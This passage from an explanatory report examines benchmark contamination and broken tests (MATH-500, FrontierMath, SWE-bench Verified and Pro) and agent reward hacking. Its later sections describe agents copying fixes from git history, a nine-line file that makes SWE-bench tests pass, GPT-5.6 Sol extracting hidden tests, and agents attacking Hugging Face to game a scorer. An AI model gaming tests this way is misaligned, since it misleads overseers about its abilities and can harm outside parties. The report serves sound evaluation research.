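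This is strong evidence that the training data contained many MATH-500 problems. Nobody could guess the missing 40% of a problem word for word more than half the time, and the ability disappeared on problems that were too new for the models to have seen. Showing only the first 60% of each problem matters because endings are often predictable. When the models saw the first 80%, even Llama completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 problems.

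Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the problems when shown only the first 60% of each, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It may have recalled the rest of each question and then solved it, so this doesn't prove that it had memorized the answers. Wu and colleagues think the training data probably included worked solutions too, because the responses contained coherent reasoning that led to the right answer.

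### Why random rewards helped

Evidence that a model saw a test doesn't establish that memory caused its improvement. Shao and colleagues suggested that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 because it wrote Python code more often. Before the extra training, 65% of its answers contained code, although the model couldn't run it and had to predict the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without it. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%.

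Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by having the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2% with the same sentence. When the researchers stopped rewarding answers with code, rewards for boxed answers no longer helped. But rewards for wrong answers still helped about as much as before on MATH-500, so code can't be the whole explanation.

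Much of the gain may have come from making up for a bad prompt that lowered the starting score. The same researchers report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training, compared with 21.4 points from training with random rewards. Wu and colleagues also found that the untrained model did much better without its official chat template, the standard text that developers put around a question.

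A random reward should encourage and discourage each habit equally often, so its power to push a model in a particular direction needs another explanation. Shao and colleagues traced the push to clipping, a part of the training method that limits how far each update can change the model. Suppose the limit is 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.5 then has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. Below 0.4, the method ignores penalties that would lower the probability further but still applies rewards that raise it. Above 0.6, it ignores rewards but still applies penalties, so the two effects roughly cancel. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. Clipping therefore strengthens whatever the model was already likely to write. When the researchers turned it off, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others,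 apparently by chance.

Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism but think it strengthens memorized answers rather than the habit of writing code. To test this, they generated arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps that no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those with five and ten steps. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain.

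They conclude that contamination was the main cause, but the experiment also changed the task and the reward. It used long arithmetic expressions instead of competition problems, and the researchers had to switch to a reward that gave partial credit for close answers. A better test would have used newly written problems matched to those in MATH-500, as GSM1k's are to GSM8K's.

Shao and colleagues' observations also complicate the idea that the model simply recalled answers. It stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which memorized answers couldn't explain. But it stopped writing code when they told the same problem as a different story. This suggests that the model had trained on many similarly worded problems with solutions in code.

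Later studies have not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that training with spurious rewards made a contaminated model more certain of the answers but less able to predict the questions, and interprets this as a sign of memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that such rewards can help without contamination, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that they can bring out any useful behaviour the model can already produce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

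The version of *Spurious Rewards* for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives practical advice that is less controversial. It recommends trying new training methods on several model families and including a run with spurious rewards as a control. If a new method raises a score by 25 points and random rewards raise it by 21, about four points of the gain can be attributed to the method.

### How contamination checks fail

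Developers usually check for contamination by searching the training data for strings of words that also appear in the test. In a typical check, *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a family of compact models, searched for matching phrases and for passages with similar meaning, then removed the affected test questions and scored the models again. Most scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Few companies publish their training data, so outsiders have to trust the result. The search can also miss paraphrases and translations of test questions. Those questions then stay in the supposedly clean version of the test and make the scores before and after removal look more alike.

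Outsiders can run a completion test like Wu and colleagues' on any model they can query. If the model clearly succeeds in completing the test questions, that is strong evidence that they were in its training data. A model that fails may still have learned from a paraphrase, or may have stopped reciting the text after later training. The test also doesn't measure how much contamination raised the model's score, as the Llemma models show.

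Another way to detect contamination is to look for text to which a model gives an unusually high probability. This signal becomes much weaker when a model has been trained on trillions of words, with most of the text appearing only once or twice. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback can erase it.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) instead uses the order of the questions to detect contamination. If a model was not trained on a test, and the order of the questions is arbitrary, the model should assign the published order no higher a probability than any other. When the published order is compared with 99 random shuffles, there is only a 1% chance that an uncontaminated model assigns it the highest probability. False accusations are therefore rare, which is a major advantage over the other methods.

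The order test works only if the model was trained on the questions in their published order. It wouldn't detect contamination if a developer had shuffled or reworded them. The test also requires the model's probabilities, which many companies don't reveal, and it isn't valid if the questions run from easy to hard. In Oren and colleagues' experiments, it reliably detected benchmarks that appeared ten or more times in the training data but missed those that appeared once.

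Fresh questions avoid many of these problems because they directly measure how much a score is inflated, whatever the cause. But a lower score on the new questions may mean only that they are harder. Fresh questions also can't detect training on the same kind of task, because it improves scores on new and old questions equally. GPT-4o's equal scores on GSM8K and GSM1k therefore don't show how much OpenAI trained it on school word problems.

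### Inflated scores in the right order

A test with inflated scores can still rank models correctly. Recht and colleagues, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image-recognition programs. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test, but the programs stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old test corresponded to larger gains on the new one. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that years of competition on the old test had done little to distort its rankings.

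Language models have followed this pattern only partly. The seven models that scored highest on GSM8K were also the top seven on GSM1k. Lower down, Math-Shepherd fell from 12th to 20th, and Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 16th to 11th. The programs that Recht and colleagues tested had mostly trained on the same official photographs, so none had an advantage. Language model developers choose their own training data, and test questions in that data may raise some models' scores much more than others'.

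Whether contamination matters depends on the claim being made. GSM8K was good enough to show that GPT-4o was better at arithmetic than Phi-2, but it was a poor way to choose between Math-Shepherd and Claude 3 Opus. Math-Shepherd scored higher on GSM8K (82.6% to 80.2%), while Claude 3 Opus scored higher on GSM1k (82.4% to 75.4%).

### Renewing tests or keeping them secret

Some tests regularly add new questions and score each model only on those published after its training data ends, so the model can't have trained on them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a programming test that collects problems from contest sites. New problems are useful here because old ones often turn up in public code. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that keeping a test up to date takes constant work. Scores from different months may also not be comparable, and new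 questions can resemble old ones, as the repeated prompts on the Arena showed.

A program can generate unlimited new versions of a question by changing the numbers. This takes little work but covers only a few types of problem, and it would not have revealed contamination in a model like Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored well when the numbers were changed.

The alternative is to keep the questions private. Scale AI had good reason to do this with GSM1k, which cost about $180,000, or $149 for each problem in the final test. But to test models that run only on their developers' computers, Scale AI had to send those companies the questions and trust them not to keep copies. It held back some extra problems in case they did. Scale AI promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025.

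Keeping the questions secret also makes outsiders rely more on the test's owner, because they can't check whether the answers are right, whether the questions are fair or who else has a copy.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The most prominent dispute over a private test concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, far more than any earlier model. The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the test.

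According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions. OpenAI has the questions and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch AI held back. OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch AI's contract limited what it could say about OpenAI's role, and Epoch AI later admitted it should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

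No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the questions. But a company that has a test's questions can benefit without training on them. It can see which kinds of problem come up and collect similar ones, or compare many versions of a model on the real questions before choosing one, and OpenAI's competitors could do neither.

The 50 held-back questions protect against large-scale memorization but little else. If a model solves 40% of the problems it hasn't seen, the gap between its scores on the 50 private questions and the other 250 has a standard error of about 7.6 points. Memorization would have to raise its score on the 250 by about 15 points before the difference was clear. A smaller increase could still put the model ahead of others.

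Another drawback of secrecy became apparent in 2026. On 11 May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of them. The reference site systems-analysis.ru counts 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of 350. The corrected test has 338 problems, of which 12 are public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset.

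The errors had survived for more than a year after Epoch AI finished the main set. If the test had been public, anyone could have reported suspected errors in the answer key. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections generally raised scores but left the order of the models much the same. The original scores had therefore understated what models could do.

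Epoch AI has since turned to unsolved problems, and in July 2026 it announced an expanded collection of them in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). One of its tests uses open problems associated with Paul Erdős and gives each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems. Epoch AI notes that the training data of every model it had tested ended before the first of these solutions appeared.

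No company can have the answers to a test of unsolved problems in advance, and computer-checked proofs reduce the need to trust an answer key. But the difficulty of an unsolved problem is hard to judge, and a forgotten paper may already contain the solution. Each published solution can enter the training data of later models, so the test has fewer usable problems as models improve.

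## The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Programming tests can't easily use an answer key, because two programmers may fix the same bug with different code. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in October 2023, instead runs a model's code to see whether it works. A 500-task version called SWE-bench Verified became a standard way for companies to report how well a new model writes software. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create Verified, stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to stop too.

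One Verified task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported on the code-sharing site GitHub that the function kernS crashed when given the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The model receives this report, called an issue, along with SymPy's code from before the fix, and edits the code. The benchmark's software then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. One gives kernS the same expression and checks the result. This test fails on the old code and passes with the fix that SymPy's developers wrote. Other tests check that what worked before still works. The model gets credit only if its code passes all the tests.

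To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. The average project had 438,000 lines of code, and the developers' own fix changed about 33 on average, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit.

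This method produces realistic tasks with little effort, but the developers wrote the tests to check their own fixes and had no reason to allow for different ones.

### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

In another task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that one of its functions ignored an option called "copy". A programmer who read the issue might reasonably make the option work. The hidden test instead required a warning that the option was being phased out, in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

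OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators and 93 professional developers to remove such tasks. Three developers separately rated each of 1,699 tasks from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how unfair the tests were. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either question. Reviewers objected to the issue in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. These and other faults eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained. The reviewers estimated that a developer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 and more than an hour for 45.

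GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on Verified. OpenAI found that scores rose even among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just made the selection easier. OpenAI also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

### From 2% to 97%

| Date | Model | Set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
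| October 2023 | Claude 2 | Original | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Original | 16% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified | 33.2% |
| February 2026 | Best reported | Verified | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | An Anthropic model | Verified | 93.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Verified | 97.0% |

The April figure comes from Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, who congratulated Anthropic on it in a Hacker News discussion. The September figure comes from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Vals AI, which runs benchmarks itself, scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. It no longer tests new models on Verified because the scores have saturated.

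Claude 2's 1.96% makes the rise look steeper than it was. Claude 2 couldn't explore the code or run anything. A keyword search chose the files it saw, and for about two-thirds of the tasks the search found none of the files that needed editing. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it the right files, it solved 4.8%. Later models worked inside software that let them search, edit and run code. On an easier 300-task subset, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early setup that, like Claude 2's, retrieved files for it, and 28.3% with a system called CodeR.

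### OpenAI's audit of the tests

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reports an audit of 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

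In 49 of these, the tests enforced details that a correct solution didn't need. One task, from the Python code checker Pylint, was to make diagrams show type information. The hidden tests imported a function named get_annotation, which the issue didn't mention. A model that solved the problem without using that name failed at the import, before the tests had checked its work.

In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behavior that the task description didn't mention. One SymPy pull request had fixed three problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the task described only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The last seven tasks had other faults.

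The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of Verified, even though each had passed a screening in which one objection was enough to remove it. The number may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. The audit would have left out a task with unfair tests if o3 had memorized its solution.

Epoch AI gave a lower estimate of the error rate. In June 2025 it called the rate relatively low, and its *SWE-bench Verified* still gives an estimate of 5–10%, or 25 to 50 tasks. It nevertheless rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

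### What a score above 84% means

If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks without having seen the solutions, the highest score for a model that hadn't seen them would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, so it failed only 15 tasks and passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Even with Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the error rate, the limit would be 95%.

The obvious explanation is that the models had memorized the solutions. OpenAI had some direct evidence of this from its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, from the website-building library Django, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the issue didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2.

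But the score alone can't establish this, because not all the faulty tasks are impossible. OpenAI chose them because o3 did not consistently solve them, so o3 may have passed some of them some of the time. A narrow test rejects many correct solutions but accepts those that happen to match the details it checks, and a model might guess a name as natural as get_annotation. A model may pass a test that is too wide by fixing more than the issue requests. The reviewers may also have judged some tasks too harshly. A score of 85% would therefore prove very little. Passing 67 or more of the 82 is harder to explain by good guesses, though later models are also better at guessing what a project's developers would want.

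Broken tests lower scores by rejecting correct code, while leaked solutions raise scores by letting models pass tasks they may not have been able to solve. The two faults do more damage together than either does alone, because a model that has memorized the leaked solution can pass a broken test that rejects other correct solutions.

Suppose two models are equally good at programming, and each passes 376 of the 418 sound tasks. One was not trained on the solutions and fails all 82 faulty tasks, so it scores 75.2%. The other has memorized the hidden requirements of half the faulty tasks, so it passes those 41 as well and scores 83.4%. The eight-point gap would look like a large difference in programming ability, although there is none. If OpenAI repaired the tests, the second model would lose this advantage but could still recall solutions to other tasks.

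### Evidence that models had seen the solutions

To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the answers and 15 turns per task to draw out details that it hadn't supplied. All three models reproduced specific details of some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini described a bug in Django's username check and wrote out the fix with the correct line numbers. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition that another Django fix had added.

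The Claude example is weaker. Claude quoted several lines of the astronomy library Astropy, along with the comment above them, but the fix had deleted those lines. They were in the public library before the fix, so Claude could have known them without seeing it. OpenAI also reports that models did better on problems they had seen, but it published no figures for this and did not say how many tasks each model could recite.

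*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) had earlier raised the suspicion that models were relying on memory. The researchers gave models the text of an issue, without access to the project, and asked which file contained the bug. The best models named the right file up to 76% of the time, according to the abstract of the conference version. Some of this may be general knowledge of famous libraries, because a programmer who has used Django for years could also guess where its username checks are.

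In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much familiarity with the projects helped models by disguising the code. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug, without changing what the code did. For example, Django's QuerySet could become LedgerSuite. Software translated the model's commands back to the real names, so the original tests could still grade the result.

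| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Renaming alone, which the researchers tested on three models, lowered scores by six to seven points, while rewording the issue made little difference. The models also took many more steps, mostly to find their way around the code. In one Django task, a model took 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

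Disguised code could simply be harder to read, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise alone doesn't lower scores, but a loss in the same proportion as on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, a difference small enough to be missed by chance.

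A model that relies on familiarity with Django isn't necessarily cheating, since people who work on Django also benefit from knowing it, but its score will be a poor guide to how it handles a company's private code. Remembering the solution itself is harder to defend. Before seeing any of the code, each model the researchers questioned could recall parts of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18% of the tasks.

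Another leak, discovered in 2025, meant that a model could look up the answer during the test, even if it hadn't seen it in training. Programmers keep a record of every change to a project, called its git history, and some of the copies given to models still included changes made after the issue, including the fix. Epoch AI now deletes the later history and cuts off network access, but the leak may have raised older scores from other testers.

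### SWE-bench Pro, recommended and then withdrawn

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI had built Pro from longer, harder tasks, and its 731 public tasks cover four programming languages instead of one. OpenAI found leaks in Pro too, but they were rarer than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, also moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* presents Pro as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

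The best score on Pro had also risen fast, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated check had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set), and a separate panel of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI puts the overall share at about 30%.

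Pro took its tasks and tests from pull requests, as Verified had, and it had many of the same faults. Some tests enforced unstated details, and some instructions left out something that the tests required. But other tests accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks.

Those lenient tests don't explain how models reached 80.3%. Even without the tasks that have lenient tests, the engineers' list contains about 180 broken tasks. If all of these were impossible, an honest score could be at most about 75%. To reach 80.3%, the best model must have passed at least 36 of them. It may have guessed the hidden requirements, remembered them, or found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some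 models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the same kind of leak that had affected Verified.

An independent audit supports OpenAI's conclusion, though with a lower figure. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, describes a review of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Its author reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

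### The creators' reply and OpenAI's interests

In the Hacker News discussion, Press responded to OpenAI's criticism of Verified. He agreed that Verified was saturated at 93.9%, but said that developers with lower scores still had room to improve. He wrote that all benchmarks saturate eventually and that his team had already built others, including one in which programs written by models compete against each other. Another participant objected that saturation wasn't OpenAI's complaint. A new benchmark with unfair tests and leaked solutions would have the same problems, even if scores on it were still low. SWE-bench still lists Verified on its site, alongside newer sets that cover more programming languages and issues that include images.

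OpenAI helped to build Verified, competed on it and then audited it, so its verdict deserves some caution. A company has reason to discredit a test on which its rivals do well, and OpenAI chose which tasks to audit based on where its own model failed. But it published evidence against its own GPT-5.2 as well as its rivals' models, and five months later it retracted its own advice about Pro. Chen and colleagues and the LessWrong author, who had no competing models, also found faults of the kinds OpenAI described.

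OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tests specifically for models. Private tests would reduce leaks, but as FrontierMath showed, secrecy can also hide errors and give an advantage to whoever has access to the questions.

### How much of the improvement was real

Broken tests can't account for the rise on Pro from 23.3% to 80.3%. If the later model passed all 249 tasks that the engineers called broken, it still passed 338 of the other 482, or 70%. The earlier model passed only 170 tasks in all, so it solved at most 35% of those 482. Even on these assumptions, the success rate on sound tasks almost doubled. Leaks may have contributed to that increase, since Pro's public tasks were available to anyone.

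The disguised version of Verified gives better evidence because it makes memorization less useful. DeepSeek-v4-Flash solved 66.8% of the disguised tasks in 2026, twice GPT-4o's score on the original tasks in August 2024. Better software around the model probably explains some of the difference, and disguising the tasks can't remove all the benefit of memorization. Still, a gap that large would be hard to explain without a real improvement in programming.

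Even a genuine pass may fall short of what a project needs. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the projects review code that had passed the tests, and they would have rejected about half of it (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). A 97% score therefore doesn't mean that a model can finish 97% of such work to the maintainers' satisfaction, though METR doesn't take the result as proof of a fundamental limit on what models can do.

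The old scores are still good evidence that 2026 models program much better than 2024 models. But they are nearly useless for choosing between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores differ by 0.8 points, or four tasks. Memorizing four function names could have raised either model's score by that much.

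## Agents that exploit the scoring of their own tests

During testing, some models raised their own SWE-bench scores by finding the developers' fixes in the projects' git histories. This can happen when a benchmark tests *agents*, language models that run commands, edit files or browse the web over many steps. The benchmark gives the agent a task and an environment to work in, and a *scorer* checks the result. The scorer may be a set of tests, a program that compares the final state of a database with the correct one, or a judge model. An agent that can reach the answers or tamper with the scorer can get credit without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, a term that covers any way of earning a score that the designers did not intend.

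### An airline agent that does nothing

Some scorers are so weak that an agent can earn points without doing the task or attacking the scorer. τ-bench tests agents on requests from customers of an airline and a shop. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The scorer passes the agent on these tasks if the database is unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that such requests make up 38% of the airline tasks, so an agent that always returns an empty reply scores 38%, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

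Like the null model on AlpacaEval, the empty agent has no ability, but it doesn't need a specially written text. Its score also makes other agents' scores hard to interpret. An agent that refused every forbidden request and completed half of the permitted ones would score 69%. If the benchmark reported the two kinds of task separately, this agent would get 100% and 50%, while the empty agent would get 100% and 0%.

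Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound agent benchmark. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and the scorer should give credit only if the agent completed the task. They checked ten popular benchmarks against a list of such requirements. Seven failed the first condition and seven failed the second.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
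|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents could overwrite the tests | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (fast code for graphics chips) | Tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (web security), in development | Scorer looked for a command in a log without checking that it had run | 32.5 points too high |
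| OSWorld (desktop tasks), Chrome section | Websites had changed since the test was built | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

The KernelBench error can occur without an exploit, because ordinary wrong code can pass a narrow test. In OSWorld, by contrast, agents failed 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks because the tasks no longer worked.

### Two audits in 2026

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a system that automates the search for such faults. BenchJack directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's software, list its weaknesses and write an exploit that gets the highest possible score without solving any of the tasks. The exploit has to run through the benchmark's official software and may use only information and actions available to a model during a real test. BenchJack found 219 separate flaws and achieved near-perfect scores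 on nine of ten benchmarks.

The exploit for SWE-bench Verified was a nine-line file. Before running its tests, the benchmark restores the original test files but leaves any new files the agent has created. The tests run in the same environment as those new files, so one of them can change every reported result to a pass.

Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or all of them. Those that affected every task caused nearly all the damage and were hard to repair. A second coding agent patched each benchmark, which stopped almost all the original exploits. But BenchJack then found new ones, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, which already kept the agent and the scorer well apart. Three rounds of patching brought the share below 10% on all four and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, a test of web browsing. A more capable agent might still find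 exploits in those two that BenchJack missed.

IQuest-Coder-V1's developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but according to Wang and colleagues, the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the git history. Without copying, it would have scored at least 61%, and higher if it could have solved some of those tasks itself.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks to see how often agents exploit tests in practice. A judge model, GPT-5.5, flagged a run if the records showed that the agent had received undeserved credit because of a fault in the test. It flagged 431 runs, or 18%.

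Flag rates varied widely around that average. Frontier Science, a set of research problems, accounted for 331 of the flagged runs. In these, agents found the paper behind a problem and copied its solution. The researchers examined only the 494 passing runs out of 960, so the judge flagged 67% of passes but 34% of all attempts. On AutoLab, another research benchmark, the judge flagged 24 of 36 runs. For five other benchmarks, the researchers had selected runs that already looked suspicious. Across the remaining runs, the judge flagged 21 of 1,377, or 1.5%. Five groups of runs had no flagged cases, and four of those came from internal test suites, whose solutions are presumably not on the web.

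The true rates may be somewhat higher. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, the judge flagged 29 of the 38 copied solutions and two of 12 honest ones.

Many of the flagged agents broke no rule. An agent with web access may search for anything, and finding the right paper is a useful skill. But the benchmark's designers wanted to measure whether a model can work out the answer itself. Runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, compared with 0.403 for the rest. In one case, the scorer of a benchmark called WildClawBench gave full credit to an empty submission.

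Other exploits are hard to see even in the code. In an example constructed by Shao, Chen and colleagues, a speed test used the same inputs for a warm-up and for the timed run. The agent's program saved its results during the warm-up, so the test measured how quickly it could look them up. Programmers routinely save results this way, so a reviewer who hadn't studied the timing procedure would see nothing wrong.

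Developers can protect their own results by looking for these problems. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the company behind the two Laguna models found that all four agent benchmarks it was reporting were vulnerable, through either leaked git history or web search. It removed the leaked history, offered the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers and found no significant reward hacking in its own runs. A reader comparing Laguna's scores with a rival's can't tell whether the rival did the same.

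### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

In June 2026, reward hacking spoiled a measurement that many people use to follow AI progress. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon* by testing it on software tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person would need. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. A ten-hour horizon refers to work that would take a skilled person ten hours. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the horizon is not the time the model spends running.

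METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended on how it treated these attempts.

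| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The shape of the curve helps to explain why the estimates differ so much. In a simple version, the chance of completing a task of length t is

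P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the horizon and k sets how steeply success falls with task length. If k is 1, an illustrative value chosen for easy arithmetic, a horizon of 11.3 hours implies a 36% chance of success on a 20-hour task. A horizon of 71 hours implies 78%, and one of 270 hours implies 93%. The horizon almost quadruples between the last two, but the success rate rises by only 15 points. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks in the set, a few more successes or failures can therefore move the estimate by hundreds of hours.

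METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting the cheating attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and gives a figure far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and may also favour the model if it cheats most on tasks it can't solve.

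Counting cheating attempts as failures is the most cautious rule, but the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours could still be wrong. It would be too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating, and too high if METR missed some cheating and counted it as success. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different estimate with different prompts. At 11.3 hours, the model would be roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

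METR had to rely instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. It judged from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

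METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was so easy to see, because OpenAI's monitoring would then probably catch worse behaviour too. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misconduct, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean either that models cheat less or that they hide it better, particularly if developers train against the detector.

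The most serious known case came a month later, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices to find out why. The agents' main aim was apparently to learn how the test scored them. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), they spent days trying to get the scorer to accept answers that should have failed.

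### Whether reward hacking leads to other misconduct

A model that exploits a coding test may have learned only a trick for coding tests, or something more general, such as that instructions don't matter when breaking them is rewarded. Generalization to reward hacking on new tasks and generalization to misconduct that earns no score need separate evidence.

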